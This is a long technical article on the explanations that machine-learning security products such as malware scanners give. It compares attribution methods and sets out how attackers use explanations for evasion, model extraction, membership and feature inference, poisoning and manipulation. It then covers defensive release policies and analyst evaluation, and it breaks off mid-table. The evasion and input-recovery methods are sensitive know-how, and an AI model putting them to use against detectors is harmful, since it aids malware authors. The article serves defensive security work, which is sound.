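# Limiting and hardening the explanations that security products give

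## What security products explain, and how attackers can use it

Malware scanners, intrusion detectors and alert-triage tools sort files and events into harmless and suspicious ones. Machine-learning models now do much of this sorting. Engineers fit a model to millions of past examples, and it scores each new one. Even the engineers struggle to understand how such a model reaches its decisions, so vendors often add an explanation, meaning any output beyond the verdict or score that gives a reason for the decision. Security analysts, who work through the alerts, use these explanations to decide whether to quarantine a file or dismiss the alert.

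Attackers can also use the explanations that security products give. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 papers on explainable machine learning in security in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey). They noted that ordinary users and adversaries handle explanations in similar ways but with opposing intent. A product's maker can respond by limiting the explanations it releases and making those it does release harder to manipulate.

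### One flagged file

*EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) is a useful example of a detector because all of it is public. It provides features from 1.1 million Windows programs and a baseline detector that judges a program without running it. The features fall into eight groups. Five describe the program's structure: general facts (such as file size), header fields, imported functions (operating-system routines that the program calls), exported functions, and the sections that hold code and data. The other three are a count of each byte value, a histogram that pairs byte values with how random the surrounding bytes look, and statistics on readable strings.

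*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) describes a version in which those groups become 2,351 numbers per file. The model adds the outputs of 100 small decision trees into a score, which the detector reports on a scale from 0 to 1. With the threshold at 0.871, Anderson and Roth caught more than 92.99% of the malicious test files and flagged under 0.1% of the harmless ones. They acknowledge that the test is relatively easy, since they labeled a file malicious only if more than 40 antivirus vendors had flagged it. In *EMBER2024* (2025), Joyce, Zak and colleagues built the successor dataset from 3.2 million newer files. It has 2,568 features and includes 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus engine missed at first.

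Now suppose that a file scores 0.96. The maker could report that one decision in at least five forms, shown here with made-up numbers.

| Form | What the recipient gets |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Malicious |
| Score | 0.96, against a threshold of 0.871 |
| Full attribution vector | 2,351 numbers, one per feature, which sum to 0.46: the gap between this score and an average score of 0.50 |
| Top-5 list | Section entropy +0.17; imports for writing into another process +0.12; no digital signature +0.08; web addresses among the strings +0.06; compile date +0.04 |
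| Category label | Packed program with signs of process injection |

An attribution is an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its influence on the score. Entropy measures how random the bytes look, and it is high in packed programs, which contain compressed or encrypted code. The top five attributions add up to 0.47, so the other 2,346 must sum to −0.01, but someone who sees only the top five can't tell how many of the others had strong, opposing effects on the score.

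Even the full vector is hard to read. EMBER's feature code maps the names of imported libraries and functions to 1,280 numbered slots, and several names can share a slot. To show "imports for writing into another process", a maker has to translate a slot number back into something an analyst recognizes.

A category label can be right about the malware and still lack fidelity, meaning that it need not match what the detector computed. Joyce and colleagues tagged their malware with 118 kinds of behavior and 52 packers, and a product could well borrow those tags. But they derived the tags from the names that antivirus products gave the files, so the tags describe the files.

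### Four ways to compute an attribution

A toy detector makes the differences visible. It has two inputs, a packing signal and an injection signal, and its score is whichever is smaller, so it raises an alarm only when both are present. The suspicious file has packing 1 and injection 3, and scores 1. A blank reference file has 0 and 0, and scores 0. (The function and the numbers are an example from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*; the malware reading is added.)

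**Gradients.** The gradient measures how much the score changes when one feature changes slightly. At the suspicious file, a little more packing raises the score one for one, while a little more or less injection changes nothing, because 3 is already well above 1. The attributions are therefore 1 for packing and 0 for injection, even though removing the injection signal would stop the alarm. The results are worse where the score is flat. Suppose a detector has a single input, and its score rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, so the only feature gets no credit for the score. Gradients also need a smooth model, such as a neural network. They aren't useful for EMBER's trees, whose score changes in steps.

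**Integrated Gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues repair the flat-region problem by adding up gradients along the straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which is correct. The attributions always sum to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline, a property called completeness. On the toy detector, the method still attributes 1 to packing and 0 to injection, because packing is the smaller signal along the whole path. The method also requires choosing a baseline. A black image works for a photograph, but it is less obvious what a blank executable looks like.

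**LIME** needs no access to the model's insides. It switches parts of the input off at random, records the detector's score for each variant, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with more weight on variants close to the original (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*). The toy file has four variants. Give the original a weight of 1, the two variants with one signal off a weight of 0.5, and the variant with both off 0.25. The best fit then credits each signal with 2/3 and adds a constant of −4/9. That predicts 8/9 for the file instead of the true score of 1, because LIME can only approximate the model from outside. Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of features at K, so LIME already produces a top-k rationale (an explanation that names only the k most influential features).

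**SHAP.** Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrow from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payout among players. Here the features are the players. SHAP asks how much the expected score changes when a feature becomes known, and averages that change over every order in which the features could arrive:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

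F is the set of all features, and v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. In the toy case, the blank file stands in for unknown features. If packing comes first, it adds 0 and injection then adds 1. If injection comes first, it adds 0 and packing then adds 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each signal 1/2. With 2,351 features there are too many subsets to enumerate, but *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) presents TreeSHAP, an algorithm that computes exact values for tree models in polynomial time.

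TreeSHAP's attributions are exact only for a given choice of how to fill in unknown features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the two standard choices give different attributions whenever features are correlated. Malware features nearly always are, since packing changes the entropy, section sizes and import table at once. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) explains how each choice distorts the attributions. One variant of SHAP fills in unknown features from other files, so it scores combinations that no real program would have. The other preserves the correlations but splits credit evenly among features that carry the same information, including features the detector ignores. If a feature the detector uses should get 0.40 and the dataset holds three redundant copies of it, each of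 the four gets 0.10.

So the same file and the same detector yield (1, 0), (1, 0), (2/3, 2/3) or (1/2, 1/2), depending on the method. Methods also disagree outside toy cases. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) ran several methods on a neural network that finds vulnerabilities in source code. For one snippet, two variables counted against the prediction under LIME but in its favor under another method. A maker who wants to protect an explanation therefore first has to specify which method's explanation to protect.

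### Where customers and attackers see them

Analyst consoles are the most obvious place where security products explain their verdicts. Sophos documents a "machine learning analysis" page that compares a file's imports, most significant strings and compiler with those of millions of known good and known bad files, so that the reader can judge how suspicious each attribute is. According to a Sophos walkthrough for customers of its endpoint product, they can request this analysis by pressing a button that sends the quarantined file to the company's laboratory, and the results arrive a couple of minutes later.

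Amazon GuardDuty monitors activity in customers' cloud accounts, analyzing events instead of files. According to AWS, its model evaluates every request to the account's programming interfaces and tracks factors such as the user, the location and the specific operation. When it flags a request, the finding lists which of those factors were unusual for that user. People can read this list in the console, as AWS's *Finding details* describes. Software can also fetch this information, and AWS's *AnomalyUnusual* (2026) specifies a data structure for the new behavior behind a finding. Machine-readable explanations are easier for customers to use in automated systems, but they also make it easier for anyone to collect thousands of them.

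Public scanning sites show less from each detector but show it to more people. VirusTotal runs submitted files through about 70 antivirus products. Joyce and colleagues include a sample report for a fictitious file, which lists each engine's category, "malicious", and a name such as "TrojanDownloader:Win32/Nemucod!ml". That name is a coarse category-level rationale, meaning that it indicates a kind of behavior or evidence but no individual features.

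None of these outputs looks like a full vector of attributions. They are nearer the bottom of the table above, while much of the attack research assumes that the attacker gets far more than these outputs provide.

### Leakage

Leakage is the information about the detector, its training data or another user's input that a recipient can learn from explanations. Detector makers worried about it long before modern explanation methods existed. Anderson and Roth note that the creators of an earlier detector, PE-Miner, withheld many of its 189 features, some of them under a non-disclosure agreement. An attacker can use leaked information in four main ways.

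The first is evasion. A malware author who reads the top-5 list knows which properties of the file did most to trigger the alarm and can work on those first. If the explanation has poor fidelity and SHAP credits a feature that the detector ignores, the author wastes effort on that feature and the analyst draws a wrong conclusion from it.

Model extraction means building a copy of the detector from its answers to queries. An attacker can then test against the copy in private. Of the 25 studies covered in *SoK*, a survey of privacy attacks through explanations (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), 13 deal with extraction. For a linear model, one gradient reveals every weight. The survey reports that, on a standard set of handwritten digits, a copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels.

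Those figures are striking, but verdicts leak information too, so the fair measure is how much explanations add. Marginal leakage is attack success with explanations minus the same attacker's success with verdicts or scores alone (the prediction-only baseline). In one of the cleaner comparisons that Oksuz and colleagues found, explanations raised the copied model's accuracy by 1.25 percentage points on handwritten digits and by 9.25 on small color photographs. The survey also lists a study on security data in which explanations helped extraction (they took the form of nearby inputs with a different verdict), but the image figures shouldn't be applied to a malware scanner.

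In a poisoning attack, the attacker slips crafted examples into the training data for the next version of the detector. This is a realistic worry for products that learn from files strangers submit. Explanations can show the attacker which features to craft, and *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* describes a backdoor attack that used them this way.

Membership inference, finally, means working out whether a given record was in the training data. For a scanner the record might be a company's unreleased program, and its presence would show that the maker had held a copy. Nine of the 25 studies pursue this goal. The evidence is harder to read than for extraction, since attacks often change several things at once: Oksuz and colleagues single out a strong one that depends on explanations and also on a new way of querying. (They add that attackers can get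 explanations by routes other than the product's own answers.)

### Manipulation

Manipulation means changing an input so that its explanation misleads, whether or not the verdict changes. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, write the basic case as a change from input x to x′ such that

$$f(x) \approx f(x') \quad\text{but}\quad g(f,x) \neq g(f,x'),$$

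where f is the model and g the explanation method. Picture the flagged file again. Its score is still 0.96, but the attacker has altered it so that the top-5 list now names an odd compile date, a missing signature and some unusual header values. Plenty of clumsy but honest software looks like that. The detector did its job, and the analyst closes the alert as a false positive.

The survey also covers attackers who have planted a backdoor in the model, a hidden response to a trigger pattern they know. These attackers can change the verdict with or without changing the explanation. Attackers can also disrupt explanations instead of using them to mislead the reader. Warnecke and colleagues warn of inputs that corrupt the computation of an explanation or slow it down.

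Most demonstrations use photographs, where an attacker can slightly change thousands of pixels without anyone noticing. A program must still run after it is changed, which restricts the attacker. The degree of restriction depends on the features, since a file's string statistics are much easier to alter than the code it needs.

### Why one defense rarely covers both

Extraction usually takes many answers, while manipulation can succeed with one file and one answer. A cap on explanations per customer therefore slows down someone copying the detector but does not stop a single doctored attachment in an analyst's queue. Cutting the vector to five features withholds 2,346 numbers from the copier, but it also means a manipulator has only five lines to falsify.

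Defenses against manipulation can fail to prevent leakage. SmoothGrad makes gradient explanations steadier by removing noise, but *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) found that the smoothed gradients improved model extraction about as much as raw ones. This is unsurprising, since a stable and faithful explanation gives accurate information to anyone who reads it.

An attacker who has extracted a copy of the model can search for misleading inputs in private, so reducing leakage should make manipulation harder. It will not make manipulation impossible, because Baniecki and Biecek also list methods that work without access to the model. Researchers mostly test leakage and manipulation separately. Oksuz and colleagues, for example, exclude attacks that only manipulate an explanation. A defense that does well in one literature may therefore never have been tested against the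 attacks in the other.

The result of any test also depends on what the attacker knows. An adaptive attacker designs the attack around the defense, knowing the explanation method, the kind of protection and its settings, but not secret keys or the random numbers behind a particular answer. Baniecki and Biecek give an example in which an attacker altered an image to distort one explanation method, and the average of several methods was distorted much less. An adaptive attacker would have known about the averaging and targeted the average instead.

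## Deciding what to protect and who sees which explanation

The maker of a security product can't choose a defense until it knows what it is defending and from whom. For each explanation the product gives, the maker has to work out which asset the explanation could expose or damage, who receives the explanation, whose file or activity it describes, and how an attacker could get hold of it.

The asset to protect may be the detector, which an attacker wants to copy or evade. It may be the training data, or the judgment of the analyst who reads the explanation. It may also be the submitted file, which makers can easily overlook because the submitter already has it. Protecting one asset often doesn't protect another. Oksuz and colleagues point out that training a model with carefully added noise can limit what it reveals about its training records. But this doesn't protect a file that a customer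 submits later, because that file is not a training record, and an attacker can still copy the detector.

The recipient, the subject and the attacker can be three different parties. Suppose a bank's scanner flags a program that one of its engineers wrote. A bank analyst requests an explanation and attaches it to a support ticket, where a dishonest contractor reads it. The analyst is the recipient, the engineer's program is the subject, and the contractor is the attacker, even though he never sent the scanner anything. The scanner's maker would overlook this risk if it considered only whether it trusts its customers.

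Oksuz and colleagues ask how the explanation reached the attacker, and they find five paths across their 25 attack studies. They argue that describing an attack only as "black-box" (the attacker can't see inside the model) or "white-box" (the attacker can), as researchers often do, isn't enough, because a service can keep its model secret and still give users gradients that reveal a great deal about it.

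### Five ways to obtain an explanation

Most of the studies assume that the target releases the explanation, so an attacker can submit a file and read the answer as any customer would. For example, a malware author could open a trial account with a malware scanner, upload a new variant every day and read the top-5 list. The scanner's maker has the most control over this path because it decides what the answer contains and how many answers each account gets.

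An attacker can also derive an explanation from verdicts or scores, even if the maker never releases one. The toy detector from the previous section scores a file by the smaller of its packing signal and its injection signal. The suspicious file scores 1, and removing either signal or both drops the score to 0. An attacker needs only these four scores to apply the SHAP formula, which gives each signal 1/2, as before. Verdicts would work just as well here, since the detector would call the file "malicious" with both signals present and "harmless" in the other three cases.

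This is why switching off the explanation endpoint (the address where software requests explanations) doesn't stop an attacker from obtaining explanations. On a real scanner this is harder, because the attacker can't delete features from a program one at a time and expect it to run. He can instead train a copy of the detector on its outputs and compute attributions on the copy. Oksuz and colleagues describe one attack on a target that returned only labels and allowed at most 500 queries. The attacker still estimated which features mattered and used the estimates to work out which records had been in the training data. In another attack, which aimed to extract the model, explanations that the attacker derived himself gave part of the advantage that released explanations give.

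All four studies that the survey's comparison tables place on this path use images, so their success rates should not be assumed to hold for malware. Switching off the explanation endpoint still has some value, because the attacker then has to use queries for every explanation he wants. This removes the extra leakage from explanations, but verdicts and scores still leak information.

In secondary disclosure, an attacker gets an explanation that the product gave to a legitimate recipient. The contractor who read the bank's ticket got one this way. Explanations can also leak through a stolen mailbox, a breached case-management system or a screenshot on social media. Authentication controls who can request a report from the product, but once an analyst pastes the report into a ticket, anyone who can open the ticket can read it, and the product has no record of it. Query limits don't help either,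 because the attacker can read the ticket without querying the product.

With privileged access, an attacker can reach material that normally stays with the people who build the model. A malware team's debugging notebook, for example, might hold raw gradients and a ranking of the training files that most influenced a decision. The only study of this path in the survey identified which records were in the training set by using self-influence, a measure of how strongly a training example affected the model's result on that same example. This leak is serious if an intruder or a disgruntled employee gets the notebook, but the study doesn't show that a customer could identify training records.

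The remaining path is a released global artifact, which describes the whole model instead of one decision. A maker might publish a small decision tree that approximates its detector, to satisfy an auditor or reassure buyers. The survey again has one study on this, which found that the stand-in model can reveal more about who was in the training data than the original does. The maker also can't count or limit queries to a file that people have already downloaded, so it has to test the artifact before publishing it.

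### What a report reveals about the submitted file

Attributions depend on the input, and an attacker can sometimes work backward from them to the input. Secondary disclosure therefore matters more than it would if a report described only the detector.

The clearest case is a linear detector, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Toma and Kikuchi (2024), in *Evaluation of Feature Inference Risk from Explainable AI metrics*, a technical report without peer review, prove that an attacker can then recover the input exactly. Changing feature i from its reference value to its actual value always changes the score by the same amount, whatever the other features are. The Shapley value is an average of those identical changes, so

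$$s_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - x_i^0) \quad\text{and therefore}\quad x_i = x_i^0 + \frac{s_i}{\beta_i},$$

where s is the attribution, β the weight, x the file's value and x⁰ the reference value. To take made-up numbers, let section entropy have a weight of 0.05 and a reference value of 5.0. A report that attributes +0.14 to entropy tells the attacker that the file's entropy was 5.0 + 0.14/0.05 = 7.8. He doesn't need to know the weights in advance. With n features, n + 1 suitably varied inputs of his own, with their attributions, are enough to work out the conversion. Only features with zero weight stay hidden, since their attribution is 0 whatever their value.

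Exact recovery requires exact Shapley values. When Toma and Kikuchi used sampled approximations, as real services usually do, some error remained even for linear models if the attacker had few examples to learn from. Linear models were still the easiest to attack of the five types they tested. The attacker's choice of training algorithm also changed the results noticeably, so a maker who tests with a poorly tuned attack will underestimate the risk.

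Most detectors aren't linear. In *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022) trained neural networks, support-vector machines and two kinds of tree model on ordinary business and medical data. They deployed the models on Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, and ran IBM's explanation software locally. They assumed that the attacker can use the service and has obtained another customer's attributions, but not the input that produced them.

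In one version of the attack, the attacker has sample data that resembles the victim's. He submits it, collects the attributions, and trains a small neural network to convert attributions back into features. With 100 queries, his estimates were off by about 10% of a feature's range on average. This figure makes the attack look more effective than it is, because many features are easy to guess. In one comparison on census income data, with each feature scaled from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.077 for the attack and 0.193 for random guesses drawn from the sample data.

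The other version of the attacker has no sample data. He submits random inputs, picks those whose attribution for a given feature is close to the victim's, and averages their values for that feature. If the candidates disagree too much, he makes no estimate. With 100 queries he produced estimates for 28% to 95% of the features, depending on the model and the data, with an average error of about 14%. (Luo and colleagues call that share a "success rate", but it includes wrong estimates as well as right ones.) Increasing the queries from 100 to 1,600 reduced the errors only slightly, so an attacker can get most of the attack's accuracy with a small number of queries.

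Tree models leaked less than neural networks. For boosted trees, the family EMBER's baseline belongs to, the attacker without sample data could estimate 29% to 47% of the features after 100 queries, compared with 39% to 95% for neural networks. Unfortunately, important features, which analysts most want to see, leaked more than unimportant ones. In the credit-card data, the average error was 0.064 for estimates of a feature that correlated strongly with the model's output (0.87) and 0.281 for one that barely correlated (0.06).

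Luo and colleagues also argue that some leakage is unavoidable. Services estimate Shapley values from a random sample of feature orders, which adds noise. If the attributions and the noise both follow bell curves, the information that an attribution carries about its feature is

$$I(x_i; s_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma_{s_i}^2}{\sigma_{\epsilon}^2}\ \text{bits},$$

where σₛ² is how much the attribution varies overall and σ_ε² is how much of that is noise. A ratio of 16 gives 2 bits, as much information as it takes to pick one of four equally likely values. The leak reaches zero only when the attribution is all noise, and then the analyst learns nothing from it either. This rules out perfect secrecy for a useful attribution. It doesn't rule out a tolerable compromise, and it doesn't prove that an attacker can always get back to a single input. An early version of the paper contained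 a theorem to motivate the attack, but its proof had an error. The revised version replaces the theorem with an observation: in the experiments, no two inputs produced the same attributions.

A maker shouldn't count on LIME to keep inputs private. Toma and Kikuchi found that attacks using LIME reports beat random guessing for every model they tried, though LIME reports leaked less than Shapley reports on average. In Luo and colleagues' test on the income data, the attack on LIME (an error of 0.188) did hardly better than guessing, but they had designed it for Shapley values.

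Neither team attacked a security product, and the largest dataset in the two papers has 170 features, far fewer than EMBER's 2,351. An attacker who recovered the byte counts and hashed import slots of a customer's program could not rebuild the program from them, but could still learn which libraries it probably uses and whether it is packed. The risk is greater for products that monitor people. If a detector scores an employee's logins, its features are facts like location, working hours and the systems that person opened, and recovering even a few of them is a privacy breach.

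Leaving out a sensitive feature may not be enough to protect it. Oksuz and colleagues describe a study by Duddu and Boutet in which an attacker inferred attributes such as race or sex from explanations, even when the model had never received those attributes, because other features were correlated with them. Many security explanations also reveal information without an attack, as when "No digital signature" states a fact about the file.

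These results should change how a maker stores reports. Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025) note that explanations can expose people whose data is submitted to a model as well as people whose data trained it. So a report should get at least the same protection as the submitted file: encryption, access only for people who need it, an access log, and a deletion date. Luo and colleagues suggest that the right to be forgotten should cover explanations too. When a customer asks the maker to delete a confidential file, the maker should also delete the full attribution vector.

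Standard protections for training data are no substitute for limiting explanations. Luo and colleagues tried dropout, which randomly disables parts of a neural network during training and helps stop it memorizing examples. Dropout mostly made the attacks more accurate, because it made the model's behavior smoother and its attributions easier to reverse.

### A release table

Once the assets and paths are written down, the maker can decide what each recipient gets. Nadeem and colleagues found that security research sometimes fails to distinguish a model's users from its builders, although builders are usually machine-learning experts and users usually aren't. Some work gives explanations to users and builders in a way that exposes them to adversaries. The table below shows one workable arrangement for the malware scanner. In it, an in-house analyst works for the maker, and a partner is another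 security company that helps with a customer's case.

| Recipient | Which files | What they receive | Handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house analyst | Any file in a case assigned to them | Score, full attribution vector, feature values | Stays in the console; the maker logs every view and deletes the vector when the case closes |
| Customer | Its own files | Verdict, score, top-5 list in plain words without numbers | Same protection as the file; limits apply to the whole organization |
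| Partner | Files the customer has agreed to share | Verdict, category label | Contract forbids passing it on; access ends with the case |
| Anonymous submitter | The file just uploaded | Verdict | Limits on uploads |

The in-house analyst sees the most detail because they have to find out why the detector made a mistake, and a top-5 list may hide the cause. This detail is also the most valuable to steal, so the table limits the analyst's access to the case they are working on. An analyst working on one customer's alert has no reason to open another customer's vectors.

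The customer needs enough information to decide whether to quarantine the file. Attribution numbers to two decimal places probably add little to that decision, but the inversion attacks use them. Whether to show the score is harder to decide, because it helps the customer rank alerts but also helps an attacker derive his own explanations. From the score, he can see when a change moves the file slightly closer to the threshold, which he can't see from the verdict alone.

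The partner often needs to know what kind of threat it is dealing with, and it can learn this from a category label. The label still reveals something about the file, so the customer should have to agree before the partner sees it. An anonymous submitter has given the maker no name, contract or reason for trust, and so should get no explanation. The drawback is that a curious home user loses a helpful explanation.

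Giving different roles different explanations is a common recommendation. Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025) reviewed 57 studies of privacy and explanations and, according to Oksuz and colleagues, recommend it along with query restrictions and monitoring. But Oksuz and colleagues found no tests of two of the proposals they list, access control and limited retention, against these attacks. The argument for the table is therefore based on ordinary security practice and on reasoning about the paths.

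### How the table fails

The table describes what the product sends out, but people then pass it on for good reasons. Suppose a customer's scanner wrongly blocks an accounting program and the supplier complains. The customer's analyst forwards the top-5 list so that the supplier can fix whatever looks suspicious. A malware author can pose as that supplier to get the list. The maker can reduce the damage with an export button that produces only the verdict and the category label, which makes the less revealing version easier to forward, although people can still take screenshots of the full list.

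A compromised console is worse, because the product treats the intruder as the analyst whose session he is using. Encrypted storage doesn't help when the console decrypts each report for its user. In a customer's console, he can read why the scanner flagged his tools and then change them, without submitting a file. In the maker's console, he may find vectors from many customers. Tying access to cases and deleting old vectors both limit how much he can see. Somebody who reviews the logs may discover the intrusion afterward.

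Attackers can also buy the product. A front company with a valid credit card gets everything in the customer row, and an attacker can use several front companies. The maker should therefore assume that malware authors will read that row, and include only what it can accept them knowing. Checking the identity of new customers makes this more expensive for attackers, but those who pass the check still receive everything in the row.

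An attacker can also combine these failures. The inversion attack needs explanations for the attacker's own inputs, which he can get by buying access, and a report about someone else's input, which he can get from a forwarded email. So the maker has to judge the table by everything one attacker could hold at once, not row by row. This is another reason to keep full vectors in-house. Then, if one leaks, an outsider has no full vectors for his own files to practice on, unless he has already built a copy of the detector good enough to produce them.

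## Measuring what an explanation is worth to an analyst

Before the maker cuts anything from an explanation, it needs to know how much the full version helps. Otherwise it can't tell whether removing the numbers from a customer's top-5 list made it less useful to the analyst. Analyst usefulness means how much an explanation improves an analyst's accuracy, speed or well-placed trust, and only a trial with people can measure that. But a computer can check some preconditions, such as fidelity to what the detector computes, on thousands of files overnight. It makes sense to run these checks first and have analysts test only the explanations that pass.

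### Computed measures

Warnecke and colleagues measure fidelity with what they call descriptive accuracy. They erase the k features that the explanation ranks highest and run the detector again:

$$DA_k(x) = f(x \mid x_1 = 0, \dots, x_k = 0)_c$$

Here c is the class the detector originally chose, so for a flagged file the result is its new malware score. Lower values are better, even though the metric is called accuracy. If the explanation found the features that mattered, removing them should make the score drop sharply.

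A variant measures the change in log-odds, where a score p has log-odds of ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose a small detector has ten features that each add a fixed amount to the log-odds, starting from a constant of −3.0. (The numbers are made up.)

| Feature of the flagged file | Added to the log-odds |
|---|---|
| Section entropy | +2.0 |
| Imports for writing into another process | +1.5 |
| No digital signature | +1.0 |
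| Web addresses among the strings | +0.6 |
| Compile date | +0.4 |
| File size | +0.3 |
| Number of sections | +0.2 |
| Exported functions | +0.1 |
| Missing debug data | +0.1 |
| Version information | −0.2 |

The features add up to 6.0, so the file's log-odds are 3.0 and its score is 0.95. If an explanation correctly names the top three features and the maker erases them, the total drops by 4.5, which lowers the log-odds to −1.5 and the score to 0.18. If a poor explanation names file size, number of sections and exported functions, erasing those lowers the total by only 0.6 and the score to 0.92. Erasing three features at random would lower the total by 1.8 on average, a useful minimum for any explanation to beat.

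Log-odds are more informative than the score when the detector is very sure. If a file starts at log-odds of 7, erasing a feature that adds 2.0 lowers its score only from 0.999 to 0.993, even though the feature contributes as much to the log-odds as it did in the first file.

Both measures can give a perfect result to a misleading explanation, as the two-signal detector from the first section shows. Gradients gave all the credit to packing, while SHAP split it equally between packing and injection. The detector needs both signals, so erasing packing alone takes the score to 0. Both explanations therefore get a perfect result for k = 1, although the gradient explanation wrongly implies that injection didn't matter. Mohseni and colleagues object that one variant of SHAP scores unrealistic inputs. The same objection applies to these measures, since a score can drop just because the altered input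 is strange.

Sparsity measures how few features an explanation marks as relevant. Warnecke and colleagues scale the attributions to lie between −1 and 1 and count the share close to zero. In the example, dividing by 2.0 puts four of the ten features within 0.1 of zero. Methods can differ widely on real programs. For one malicious Android app, LRP, which traces the score backward through a neural network, marked 14 features above 0.2, while LEMNA, which approximates the detector from outside, marked 2,048.

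Completeness here means that a method returns a usable explanation for every possible input, which is not what it meant for Integrated Gradients. LIME and sampled SHAP can fail this test because they need some of their random variants of the input to get the opposite verdict. Deleting features easily makes a malicious app look harmless but rarely makes a harmless app look malicious. On one Android detector, only 31% of harmless apps had at least 5% of their variants classified as malicious, and an analyst could get an explanation of all zeros. This failure matters most for products that also explain why they cleared a file.

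Stability is the overlap between the top features when the same method explains the same file twice. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and LRP scored a perfect 1.0. LIME, LEMNA and sampled SHAP stayed below 0.5 on all four systems tested, so an analyst who reopened an alert could find half the list replaced. TreeSHAP should avoid this problem because it computes exact values. Efficiency is whether the explanation arrives without delaying the analyst. On the same Android detector, SHAP took about 9 seconds per app and LRP about 8 milliseconds.

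A maker has to test explanation methods on its own detector, because a method that does well in one study can do poorly in another. Integrated Gradients had the best overall descriptive accuracy of the six methods that Warnecke and colleagues compared. *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) tested four methods on a neural network that ranks alerts from a university's security team. It measured how well the attributions of randomly chosen features predicted the change in the model's output when those features were replaced. DeepLIFT, a close relative of Integrated Gradients, had an average correlation of 0.76, while Integrated Gradients came last with 0.18. The two papers use different metrics, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

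### Why fidelity isn't usefulness

If a detector relies on features that have little to do with security, a faithful explanation will show them. Warnecke and colleagues found, for example, that their PDF malware detector relied partly on how many US-letter-sized boxes a document contained. This finding is useful to an engineer because it reveals a flaw in the training data, but it is almost no help to an analyst deciding whether to open the document.

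An explanation can also be faithful but unreadable. On a detector of source-code vulnerabilities, Integrated Gradients had nearly the best descriptive accuracy of the six methods. But many of the items it highlighted were semicolons, brackets and equality signs, and Warnecke and colleagues concluded that an analyst would struggle to benefit from the explanations.

Formal guarantees don't solve this either. Mohseni and colleagues prove that the variant of SHAP that preserves correlations can reverse the sign of the attribution it gives to a feature the detector never uses. Suppose a detector uses only entropy, and byte count is correlated with entropy. The attribution for byte count is half the difference between the average score of files with the same byte count and the average score of all files. If those averages are 0.7 and 0.5 in one dataset, byte count gets +0.10. If they are 0.3 and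 0.5 in another, it gets −0.10. The detector and the file haven't changed, but the analyst now reads the same byte count as evidence that the file is benign.

Kalakoti and colleagues checked explanations against expert judgment by comparing each method's top features with five that the university's analysts considered important. On average, DeepLIFT recovered 68% of the five and Integrated Gradients 34%. They treat the overlap as validation, but it measures agreement with the analysts' beliefs about alerts. If the model had learned a shortcut, an explanation that accurately revealed it would score badly on this test, and a misleading one could score well.

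Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics for Interpretability, Trustworthiness, and Usability*, interviewed security experts about explanations from several methods. The malware expert said he or she would use only the methods that ranked certain image-position features first. That criterion favors explanations that confirm what the expert already thought. The experts rated explanations for log analysis and altered images "low" on both fit with their own knowledge and practical value, and rated those for malware slightly higher. The researchers interviewed very few people and did not measure whether the explanations changed a decision.

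### What to measure in people

The obvious outcomes to measure are triage accuracy (the share of alerts the analyst classifies correctly) and time per alert. Workload matters too, because an explanation that helps for ten minutes may be exhausting over a shift. Researchers usually measure workload with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate things like mental demand, effort and frustration.

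Trust is harder to measure. A questionnaire can show that analysts trust a tool more, but that is only good if the tool deserves it. The better test compares how often analysts agree with the tool when it is right and when it is wrong. Agreeing when it is wrong is over-reliance, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this happens when people either act on bad advice or miss a problem because the tool didn't flag it. A trial in which the detector is always right can't measure either form.

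Such trials are scarce. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 core studies of AI for handling alerts and found that only a small subset had evidence from real operations.

### Comparing styles of explanation

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025), a study from Palo Alto Networks, compared four styles of explanation. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each sorted 16 simulated alerts, four per style, into real threats, benign anomalies and false positives. Each alert came with an AI recommendation. One style showed the AI's confidence as a bar, and another gave a reason in two or three sentences. The counterfactual style described what would have changed the recommendation, as in "if the source address were not on a threat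 list". The hybrid style showed the confidence bar and let the participant open a written reason.

| | Confidence | Written reason | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Time per alert | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
| Workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust score (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |

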